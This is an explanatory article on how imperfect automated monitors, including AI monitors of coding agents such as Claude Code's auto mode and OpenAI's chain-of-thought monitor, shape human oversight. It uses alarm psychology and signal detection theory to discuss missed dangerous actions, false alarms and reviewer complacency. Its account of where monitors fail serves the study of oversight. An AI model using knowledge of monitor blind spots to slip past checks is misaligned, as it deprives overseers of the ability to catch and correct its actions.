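# How imperfect AI monitors change human oversight of AI systems

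## What does a person working behind an imperfect monitor have to do?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. AI systems now produce more than people can read, so developers increasingly put a monitor between the two. A monitor is a second automated system, here usually an AI model too, that raises a flag when a case may be a problem. The reviewer is the person who judges cases with the monitor's help or decides on the cases it sends. Monitors miss some problems and flag many things that are harmless. These mistakes do damage directly, and they also change how the reviewer works. Psychologists noticed this change with cockpit and control-room alarms long before language models existed.

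Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands and edits files. By default, it originally paused before each of these actions and showed an approval prompt asking the user to allow or refuse it. Over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for its individual and team plans, as described in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A second model now checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts come back.

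A user of this system reads very little of what the agent does. A person could work behind a monitor in at least three other positions, and the position determines which of the monitor's mistakes they could correct.

### Four places for the reviewer

In the most familiar arrangement, the reviewer sees every case and treats the monitor's flags as hints. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, gives an example from radiology. Software marks suspect regions on a head scan and estimates the probability of a bleed, while a radiologist reads the same scan. The radiologist can still find a bleed that the software missed, because they see the whole image. But they have just as many scans to read, and they have to search the unmarked ones as carefully as before, which is harder once the software has been right for a few months.

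In one arrangement, the reviewer sees only what the monitor flags. OpenAI oversees the coding agents its staff use this way. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor reads the full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and tool use, and passes on only the interactions that appear problematic. OpenAI argues that this also limits how much of its employees' work other people read. The reviewer's job becomes much smaller and changes to telling correct flags from false ones. The reviewer never sees the problems the monitor misses, so even a flawless reviewer can catch no more than the monitor does.

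A reviewer can also judge a case before seeing whether the monitor flagged it. For example, a radiologist might write down a reading before switching on the software's marks. This takes longer than an unaided review, but the reviewer forms an opinion before the monitor can influence it. The reviewer then has to settle any disagreements, which requires some idea of when to defer to the monitor.

Claude Code's auto mode belongs to another type, in which the monitor decides alone and escalates a case (hands it to a person for decision) only when the work gets stuck. The reviewer gets few cases this way and starts each one with little knowledge of what led up to it. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the same difficulty in chemical plants and other process industries. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get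 a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no time to do this and acts on very little information. A developer is in much the same position when asked to approve or refuse a command from an agent that has been working alone since lunch.

### What the monitor gets wrong

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well a detector, human or machine, separates real signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI. The theory applies equally well to the monitor.

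A monitor's hit rate is the share of real problems it flags, and a miss is a real problem it does not flag. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real problems, which depends on the work being monitored and not on the quality of the monitor. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that point to a real problem.

People easily confuse the hit rate with the positive predictive value, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and the monitor has a hit rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 89% comes from a test in which Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. The other figures are assumed for illustration.

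| | Monitor flags it | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,088 | 98,912 | 100,000 |

The monitor raises 1,088 flags, of which 89 are correct, so its positive predictive value is about 8%. A reviewer who works through the flags will find that about eleven of every twelve are false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a monitor's usefulness when problems are rare. This monitor classifies 98,990 of the 100,000 actions correctly, an accuracy of 99%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be useless and still have an accuracy of 99.9%.

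The cause is the base rate. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so a small percentage of the harmless ones is still many more actions than a large percentage of the dangerous ones. If one action in ten were dangerous, the same monitor would have a positive predictive value of about 91%. Alarm designers have struggled with this for decades. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba) showed that even a car alarm with a high hit rate and few false alarms will mostly sound when no crash is coming, because crashes are rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) made the same point about automated detectors in general, including very sensitive ones with very strict warning criteria.

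The flags are still useful. An action has a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous before the monitor checks it, about one in twelve if the monitor flags it, and about one in nine thousand if it doesn't. But the right answer for a flagged action is still nearly always "this is fine", and people do not stay alert when reviewing many cases like that.

Could the developer simply make the monitor stricter? Many monitors give each action a score for how suspicious it looks. The flagging threshold is how suspicious an action must look before the monitor flags it, and a developer can move it. Moving it does nothing for the monitor's ability to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. That ability is its sensitivity, which researchers write as d′ ("d-prime"). If the scores of the dangerous actions and those of the harmless ones form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between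 the peaks, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the monitor in the example, d′ is 1.227 − (−2.326), or about 3.55. That is high compared with the d′ of about 2 for an observer who gets 84% of the problems and 84% of the harmless cases right. If we hold d′ at 3.55 and move only the flagging threshold, we get the following results for the same 100,000 actions.

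| Flagging threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 11% | 99 | 10,989 | 0.9% |
| Middle | 89% | 1% | 89 | 999 | 8% |
| High | 68% | 0.1% | 68 | 100 | 40% |

The strictest version gives the reviewer 168 flags, two in five of them real, but lets 32 dangerous actions through instead of 11. The most lenient version misses only one dangerous action but produces about 11,000 flags, and few organisations would assign enough staff to review them. Only a monitor with a higher d′ improves both columns at once. A single figure for a monitor's "reliability" can therefore mislead, which complicates attempts to find a crossover reliability, below which people do worse with an aid than without it.

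### Acting on flags and trusting silence

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that operators can learn from experience roughly how often an alarm is real and how often silence is safe, but can't observe the monitor's hit rate or false-alarm rate in the same way. These two impressions drive separate habits, one for responding to alarms and one for responding to silence.

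Compliance is acting on a flag when the monitor raises one, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it raises none. The distinction comes from the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), he gave students a task that resembled running a production line, with a warning light, and varied how informative the light was. The students only partly adjusted to its quality, and they kept responding to warnings that carried no information. The results suggested that trust in a warning system has these two dimensions, and Meyer later developed the idea into a general analysis in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

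If compliance and reliance are separate, different errors should reduce each one. False alarms lower the monitor's positive predictive value and should reduce compliance, so that people respond to flags more slowly or skip them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses make the monitor's silence less trustworthy and should reduce reliance, so that people go back to checking unflagged cases themselves. The evidence for this separation is mixed. Several of the experiments that Manzey and colleagues review support it, but in others, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance.

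In the worked example, the reviewer also gets far more feedback about the monitor's flags than about its silence. The reviewer sees the 999 false flags, but the 11 misses lie among 98,912 silent cases, and nobody may ever learn of them unless something breaks. So the reviewer has plenty of reasons to stop complying with flags and almost none to stop relying on silence, even though the misses are the errors that do the harm. Researchers call the result complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants.

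A reviewer's reliance on the absence of a flag also depends on where the developer places the reviewer in the process. If the reviewer sees only flagged cases, the organisation has already decided that nobody will look at the rest, so the reliance is its decision rather than the reviewer's habit. A reviewer who must judge a case before seeing whether it was flagged can't rely on the absence of a flag in that first judgement, but can still do so in the second.

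If a reviewer must respond to a flag without looking any further, the sensible policy depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 999 false flags for 89 correct ones, stopping every flagged action is worthwhile if letting a dangerous action through does more than about eleven times as much harm as a needless stop. A reviewer should therefore stop a command that might wipe a company's database, even though the flag is probably wrong, but let a slightly untidy edit through. A reviewer who follows this logic treats all flags of one kind alike. Many people in alarm experiments instead respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe to be true, which in effect means ignoring some real ones at random.

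A person reviewing an AI agent's flagged actions can act on a flag or ignore it, but can usually also check it first by reading the command, the files it touches and the agent's explanation. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang use a smoke detector to illustrate the difference between acting immediately and checking first. They call leaving the building as soon as the alarm rings "blind compliance", and looking for smoke before deciding "verified compliance". Checking is the reason to have a person there, but it takes time from their other work. At two minutes a flag, checking all 1,088 flags takes 36 hours, 33 of which are spent on harmless actions.

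### From control rooms to AI

Most of what researchers know about these habits comes from aircraft, factories and power stations. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in the classic account of the problem that engineers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is watching the automation. But vigilance experiments since the 1950s had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a mostly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but Bainbridge doubted that they would notice if the alarm failed after the system had worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log would not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing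 what they are.

A more serious difficulty, Bainbridge thought, is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then has the operator check that it is doing the job well. When a computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen, and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the person watching "has been given an impossible task" if human judgement was inadequate for the decision to begin with.

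In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people miss its failures or adopt its errors. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped, often because it raises false alarms. They blamed much of the disuse on designers who ignored the base rate when trading false alarms against misses, which is the mistake illustrated by the example of the 100,000 actions.

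Researchers applied this work to AI oversight partly because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues use the older research to work out what those people could realistically achieve. They distinguish three roles, which they consider increasingly demanding: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and working with it so that the two do better together than either would alone. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), find Bainbridge's irony in medical diagnosis, where developers build AI to overcome the imperfections of human experts and hospitals then appoint those experts to oversee it. Similarly, Anthropic introduced Claude Code's automatic check partly because many users seemed to approve actions by reflex, yet when the agent gets stuck, the decision returns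 to those same users. The company also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

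## Is there a reliability below which an aid makes people worse?

An organisation with a mediocre monitor has to decide whether its reviewers would do better without it. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled 20 studies of people working with alarms and detection aids that made mistakes. It concluded that an aid was worse than no aid if its reliability, the share of all cases it classifies correctly, was below about 70%. Human factors researchers often quote this figure.

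### Where the 70% comes from

Wickens and Dixon used only experiments that compared people working with an imperfect aid to people doing the same task without one. Participants had to be able to see all the raw information the aid used, and had to know, from practice or instructions, that the aid could be wrong. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the calculation in *Separation Management*, a technical report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, though they say it used 16 studies rather than 20. Wickens and Dixon drew 35 comparisons from the studies. They scored each one 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because one version of an aid was significantly better or worse than another version that itself differed from no aid. They fitted a straight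 line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Many participants were doing a second task at the same time, such as flying a simulated aircraft. Wickens and Dixon found that performance depended more on the aid's reliability when workload was high. Busy people have little attention to spare for the raw information, so they rely on the aid and its errors hurt their performance more.

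The scoring throws away a lot of detail. A large loss in a small experiment may not reach significance and so counts as 0, while a trivial loss in a very large one counts as −1. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes, which express the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because these had no usable comparison with unaided people, and added three others. That left 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and this line fitted them best:

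benefit = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The estimated benefit crosses zero at 65% reliability, close to the original figure. But the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%, which includes aids that perform no better than chance. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in benefit. Neither the hit rate nor the positive predictive value had a statistically significant relationship with benefit.

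There is even less evidence that aids do harm. Only two of the 12 studies found that people did worse with an aid, and both came from one research group using similar flight simulations. Without them, there would be no crossover to calculate. All nine losses occurred on lower-priority tasks in experiments where people did several tasks at once, and two of them, both small, occurred with aids that were 80% reliable. People did better with the aid in all 19 comparisons where they had only one task, and two of those gains were large even though the aid was right only 67% of the time.

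Other experiments put the crossover in different places. In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues asked people to recognise types of vehicle and estimated that an aid with a reliability of about 55% made no difference. The aid changed how fast people worked but not their overall accuracy, so the 55% is a figure for speed. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) found that an aid with a reliability of 60% still helped people with a very difficult search for military targets in a drone simulator. Wickens and Colcombe put the crossover at around 75% in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*.

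### What "70% reliable" leaves out

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring reliability as percent correct, which depends on the aid's d′, its flagging threshold and the base rate. If half of all cases are problems and the aid makes both kinds of mistake equally often, an aid that is 75% correct has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. Its d′ is then 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35. At 70% correct, d′ is about 1.05.

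When problems are rarer, aids of very different quality can have the same percent correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are problems. Each of these three invented aids classifies 750 cases correctly.

| Aid | Problems flagged, of 100 | Harmless cases flagged, of 900 | d′ | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 180 | 0.3 | 14% |
| B | 75 | 225 | 1.35 | 25% |
| C | 95 | 245 | 2.25 | 28% |

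Aid A is barely better than guessing, while aid C finds nearly every problem.

The same thing happened in the studies that Rein and colleagues pooled. Two of them, by Hitchcock and colleagues and by St. John and Manes, each tested an aid listed as 95% reliable. The first aid had a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 3% (d′ of about 1.6), and the second had rates of 95% and 5% (d′ of about 3.3). People gained about half a standard deviation from the first aid and about six from the second. The first aid missed most targets but still counted as 95% reliable because the reported rates imply that targets made up only about 5% of its cases.

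Percent correct is also a poor guide to how people behave. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled studies of how people respond to aids. It found that people more often acted on alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms were real (a higher positive predictive value), and trusted silence more when it was more often safe. The analysis did not compare aided with unaided performance, so it gives no new estimate of the reliability below which an aid makes people worse.

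Even d′ and percent correct together are not enough to predict whether an aid will help. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge showed a failure on half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one of two aids that were each 60% reliable. One of these caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The two aids had the same d′ but different flagging thresholds. Students without an aid detected failures with a d′ of 3.03. Those with the miss-prone aid scored 2.61, which was not a significant drop with eight students per group, and those with the false-alarm-prone aid scored 2.04.

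Both of these aids should have helped. The false-alarm-prone aid was silent on eight trials, and none of them had a failure. The miss-prone aid raised an alarm on eight trials, and all of them had a failure. The students knew which kind of mistake their aid made, so they could have trusted it on those eight trials, ignored it on the other 72 and done slightly better than the students who worked alone.

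### Why an informative aid should never hurt

Signal detection theory gives the best result that a person and an aid can reach together. If the two make their errors independently and the aid reports a graded score instead of a plain yes or no, the best possible combined sensitivity is:

d′ together = √(d′ person² + d′ aid²)

A person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 1.0 could together reach √(1.5² + 1.0²), or about 1.8, if the person weights each source of evidence in proportion to its d′. An aid with a d′ of zero would leave the person's d′ unchanged, so under this formula there is no reliability below which an aid makes people worse.

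A monitor that only raises a flag or stays silent gives the person less to work with. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best result for this case and found that a small change to the formula approximates it well:

d′ together ≈ √(d′ person² + d′ aid² − 0.3 × d′ person × d′ aid)

The same person and aid would now reach about 1.7. The gain is often tiny when one partner is much better than the other. For example, a person with a d′ of 1.0 reaches only about 1.08 with an aid whose d′ is 0.5.

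These are upper limits, and most simple ways of using an aid fall well short of them. The next table shows the results for the person with a d′ of 1.5 and the aid with a d′ of 1.0 when half the cases are problems and each makes as many misses as false alarms.

| How the person uses the aid | Cases judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Combines a graded score ideally | 82% |
| Combines a yes-or-no flag ideally | 80% |
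| Ignores the aid | 77% |
| Tosses a coin whenever they disagree | 73% |
| Defers to the aid as often as the aid is right | 72% |
| Always follows the aid | 69% |

The aid is right 69% of the time, just under the 70% crossover, and would still help an ideal user. But a person who settles disagreements with it by a fixed rule, whatever the case, ends up with an accuracy between their own and the aid's, so for them the crossover is their own unaided accuracy. To gain from an aid less accurate than they are, they must recognise the cases where they are unsure and the aid is likely to be right. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* argues that, for decision aids in general, someone who can't tell when the advice is likely to be wrong would do better to routinely accept it or routinely ignore it than to weigh it up each time.

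This would explain why estimates of the crossover vary so much. The students watching the gauge had a d′ of 3.03 on their own, equivalent to about 94% correct, so an aid that was right 60% of the time could make them much worse. The drone search was very difficult, so people had more to gain from an aid that was no more reliable.

The formulas also assume that the person and the aid err independently, which may not hold when an AI monitor and a reviewer read the same text and the same cases are hard for both. If the person accounts for this overlap in evidence, it reduces the possible gain from the aid but doesn't turn it into a loss. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who don't account for the overlap and count the shared evidence twice. If the overlap is severe, the AI adds little new information, and the double counting can make their decisions worse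 than they would have been without the AI.

### What people do with an aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how far people using an aid fall short of the ideal. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, when the true mix was about 52 to 48. Alone, they got about 84% right. On other trials, an aid gave its answer before the image appeared. The aid was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3), and the participants knew this. With its help they got about 90% right, less than the 93% they would have got by copying it every time.

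People's d′ rose by 0.54 on average but ended 1.0 below the ideal combination. In two of the experiments the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, but people did no better with this number. One of these experiments also awarded points for correct answers, with no clear effect. As far as the researchers could tell, people rightly required less evidence to choose a colour when the aid had named it, but they adjusted only about half as much as they should have.

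Results from other tasks are similarly discouraging. In *Measuring the efficiency of automation-aided performance*, people searched simulated baggage scans with an aid that was again 93% reliable, and did about as well as if they had deferred to it half the time. McCarley (2020) reported that people combined their judgements much less efficiently with an aid's than with another person's. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley changed how an aid displayed its advice, but this did not change how people depended on it.

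People given graded advice can perform worse than the aid alone. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), participants saw either plain flags or four levels of warning. When the aid was 90% reliable, its own d′ was 2.56, but people who saw the graded warnings reached only 1.87. Only six people worked at each level of reliability and nobody worked without an aid, so the experiment can't show at what reliability an aid starts to make people worse.

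People who give an aid too little weight lose some of the benefit of a good aid, but they aren't harmed by doing this with a bad one. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, but the 60% aid did not. Yet people came closest to the best possible result with the 60% aid, because the ideal user would also have given it very little weight. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the same pattern among 127 participants, who fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People seem to adjust too little for an aid's reliability.

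Giving an aid too little weight can't explain a crossover, because at worst people then perform as well as they would have alone. They do worse than that only when they give a poor aid too much weight or attention. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations show that people who over-trust an aid much weaker than they are can do worse than they would unaided, while those who under-trust it lose nothing. The same risk arises when people judge AI output with help from an AI that is less accurate than they are. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below the crossover, even though they would do better to ignore it. In Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, students went along with about a third of the false alarms.

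An unreliable aid can also draw attention away from other tasks. Taken together, the two groups of students with unreliable aids were also worse at the joystick task, and the difference appeared early in each trial, before any failure or alarm. They were apparently watching the gauge more because they didn't trust the aid to detect failures, yet they still detected fewer failures themselves.

A lower score on the aided task does not always mean the aid did harm. Schuler also ran experiments in which people tracked a target while looking for threats, and they accepted some loss of accuracy in finding threats to attend more to the tracking. If an experimenter measures only the aided task, this kind of sensible trade looks like harm.

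Where an aid points can matter as much as how often it is right. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, asked people to look for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds. A simulated AI judged each picture, and in half of the experiment it also highlighted the supposed fault. The highlights made people faster, and highlights that marked the real fault helped. But people made more errors when the AI correctly judged a mould faulty and highlighted an intact area, which a count of correct verdicts would not record as a mistake. Eye tracking showed that they then searched the rest of the picture less and looked at the actual fault less often.

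### A monitor for rare events

If only one action in a thousand is dangerous, the 70% crossover is useless as a pass mark, because a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they assessed Conflict Probe, which warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before aircraft may come too close. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether the probe was accurate enough to display on the radar controller's screen. Most pairs of aircraft never come near each other, so the answer depended on how many of those pairs the researchers counted. The probe's reliability was above the whole confidence interval for the crossover when they gave it credit for a large set of pairs it had correctly left alone, and below the whole interval when they gave it no credit for such pairs. They recommended asking controllers which pairs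 were worth counting.

The developer of an AI monitor also has to choose which actions to count when reporting its percent correct. Every routine file read that the monitor correctly ignores raises the figure, even though no reviewer would have hesitated over it. The figure would be lower but more informative if it covered only actions a reviewer might plausibly worry about.

The problems in the alarm experiments were also far more common than those most AI monitors look for. Failures occurred on half the trials in the gauge experiment, and 30% of the bags in Zhou's study contained a forbidden item. Extending a line fitted to such experiments to problems that occur in one case in a thousand is guesswork, particularly since people search differently when they almost never find anything.

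The theory is more useful here than the crossover because it includes the base rate. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table*, gives the rule for an ideal user when a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. The user should call a case a problem if their own evidence favours that conclusion by more than (1 − p)/p to 1, where p is the chance of a problem given the aid's output. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, a flag lowers the required evidence from 999 to 1 to about 11 to 1, so the reviewer still needs good evidence of their own before calling the action dangerous. The requirement falls further if a miss does more harm than a needless stop.

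The crossover research also assumes that people without the monitor can see everything it sees and have time to look at it, as the unaided people in Wickens and Dixon's comparison could. This is true of a radiologist who reads every scan, or an engineer who inspects each change to a production system. Such reviewers may well be better than a weak monitor, and the experiments give reason to worry that the monitor will make them worse, especially if they are busy with something else. Finding out requires measuring the same reviewers with and without the monitor, at a realistic base rate and with their usual other work, and counting misses and false alarms separately.

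Without a monitor, most of a coding agent's actions would go unread, or a user would approve them by reflex. A monitor that catches two thirds of dangerous actions could therefore prevent a lot of harm, even if it would have distracted a careful reviewer who read everything.

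## What do false alarms do to the people who answer them?

When problems are rare, most flags are false alarms. For example, only one in twelve flags from the coding agent's monitor was correct. Such a monitor can still prevent harm, but only if people keep responding to its flags. A warning system can lose credibility after a false alarm, which is called the cry-wolf effect after Aesop's fable. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) reports laboratory experiments on this effect. The experiments began with a simple threat, then added a means of protection, time pressure and a task to do in the meantime. In some of them, Breznitz tried to restore credibility by explaining why the alarm had been false. Breznitz looked for the main effects first and studied personality differences afterwards.

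### Answering alarms as often as they are true

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) tested how false alarms affect people who are busy with other work. While 138 students did a demanding computer task, alarms interrupted them with coloured lights and sounds from airliner cockpits. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reported that about 90% of the students roughly matched the share of alarms they answered to the share that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% answered all the alarms or none of them. The urgency of an alarm and the difficulty of the main task made only a modest difference.

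People do the same thing in tasks without alarms. Ellerby and Tunney note in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* that people who choose repeatedly between uncertain options tend to spread their choices across them, even when this lowers their total reward.

Matching seems reasonable, but it is never the best policy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Let p be the share of alarms that are true and r the share the person answers, picked at random. Ignoring a true alarm costs M, and answering a false one costs F. The average cost per alarm is then:

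cost = r(1 − p)F + (1 − r)pM

This is a straight line in r, so its lowest point is at one end. The person should answer every alarm if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, and none if it is smaller. The losses below are for 100 alarms, 25 of them true, with each needless answer counted as 1.

| Policy | Ignoring a true alarm costs 1 | Ignoring a true alarm costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 75 | 75 |
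| Answer 25 at random | 37.5 | 394 |
| Answer none | 25 | 500 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a person who matches their response rate to the share of alarms that are true would do better to ignore every alarm. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, matching does five times as much harm as answering every alarm, because about 19 of the 25 real problems get no answer. Matching misses an even larger share of real problems when true alarms are rarer. A reviewer who matched the coding monitor's 8% would act on 89 of its 1,088 flags and stop about seven of the 89 dangerous actions it had caught.

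All this assumes that the person randomly chooses which alarms to answer. Someone who checked every alarm perfectly would also answer 25 out of 100, all of them true. A response rate that matches the share of true alarms is therefore a mistake only when the person has no other information about which alarms are true, so it matters whether people can check.

Manzey and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 256 participants, who did a quality-control task alongside other work. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not check an alarm before responding. When half the alarms or fewer were true, most people left many unanswered, but not everyone matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. According to Schuler, most people either followed at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%, and they ignored that many only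 when no more than half were true. Probability matching is therefore less common than Bliss's 90% suggests.

In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against the raw data, though this took time away from another task. They ignored far fewer alarms. This was still true when Manzey and colleagues made checking more laborious, but when they added a further task, participants went back to ignoring alarms. Being busy seems to have mattered more than the effort of each check.

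People's behaviour may also change quite suddenly when the share of true warnings crosses a certain level. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of experiments by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, and slowly when 25% were.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

If compliance and reliance are as separate as Meyer's distinction implies, false alarms should reduce only the first and misses only the second.

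Much of the evidence comes from University of Illinois experiments in which pilots flew a simulated drone between waypoints, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures with the help of an alarm. In the experiment that Dixon and Wickens published in 2006, the alarm was 67% reliable and made either five false alarms or five misses. Schuler counts the result as support for the prediction, because false alarms mainly hurt the detection of failures and misses mainly hurt the other tasks. Dixon and colleagues instead thought that false alarms had affected both compliance and reliance, but that the measures were too weak to establish it.

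*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the experiment with 39 student pilots and tracked their eyes. There were ten failures. One alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while another gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers described both as 60% reliable.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
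|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked at the gauges within four seconds of hearing it, as fast as those with a perfect alarm. Those who had heard several false alarms took 16 seconds, and then apparently spent another seven confirming that the failure was real. It took only three false alarms to produce this dangerously large cry-wolf effect. The effect also depended on workload, since every group detected every failure when pilots were not inspecting a target.

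The last row of the table is about reliance. As predicted, pilots went back to checking the gauges when their alarm missed failures. But pilots with the false-alarm-prone system also looked at the gauges nearly twice as much as those with a perfect alarm, even though the false-alarm-prone system had missed only one failure. With about ten pilots in each group and so few errors, this difference could be due to chance.

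Dixon and colleagues designed the gauge-and-joystick experiment to find out how false alarms affect the people who answer them. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a problem, but only 56% of its alarms were true. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms, but when it stayed silent, all was well only 56% of the time.

As predicted, false alarms reduced compliance. After a true alarm, students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to report the failure, compared with 0.37 seconds for those with the miss-prone aid and 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect one. Students with no aid took 0.91 seconds, so they were faster than students who received a correct alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid.

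The researchers measured reliance by how well students followed the joystick target in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. A student whose aid never misses a failure has no reason to look at the gauge until the aid sounds. Yet students with the false-alarm-prone aid followed the target significantly worse than those with the perfect aid. Their average error was also higher than the miss-prone group's, at 243 compared with 182, but that difference was not significant. So false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

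One of the three explanations Dixon and colleagues offer is that frequent alarms disrupted people's joystick control. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so its users were interrupted more often than anyone else. Interruptions would account for poor control after an alarm, but control was measured before the alarm, so the disruption would have to last into the next trial.

Another possibility is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. People who check the gauge know at once that an alarm was false, but they may not notice a miss until later. Enough visible errors could persuade them that the aid is bad, and they would then distrust its silence as well as its alarms. This fits Breznitz's idea that credibility belongs to the whole warning system rather than to one kind of signal.

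Finally, the students may have been watching the gauge to prepare for the next alarm. An alarm came on nine trials out of ten and was nearly as likely to be false as true, so watching the gauge beforehand would help them judge it. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because these students responded so slowly, but they might have been even slower without looking ahead. If this explanation is right, the students checked the gauge early because they expected to have to verify an alarm, not because they distrusted the aid when it was silent.

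Other experiments suggest the opposite. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. In one experiment, the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In a second, with twelve new pilots, it made four misses and 16 false alarms. The new pilots responded about one second more slowly when the cursor was easy to control, which looks like a mild cry-wolf effect. But they were much better at telling dangerous aircraft from harmless ones (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89) and controlled the cursor better.

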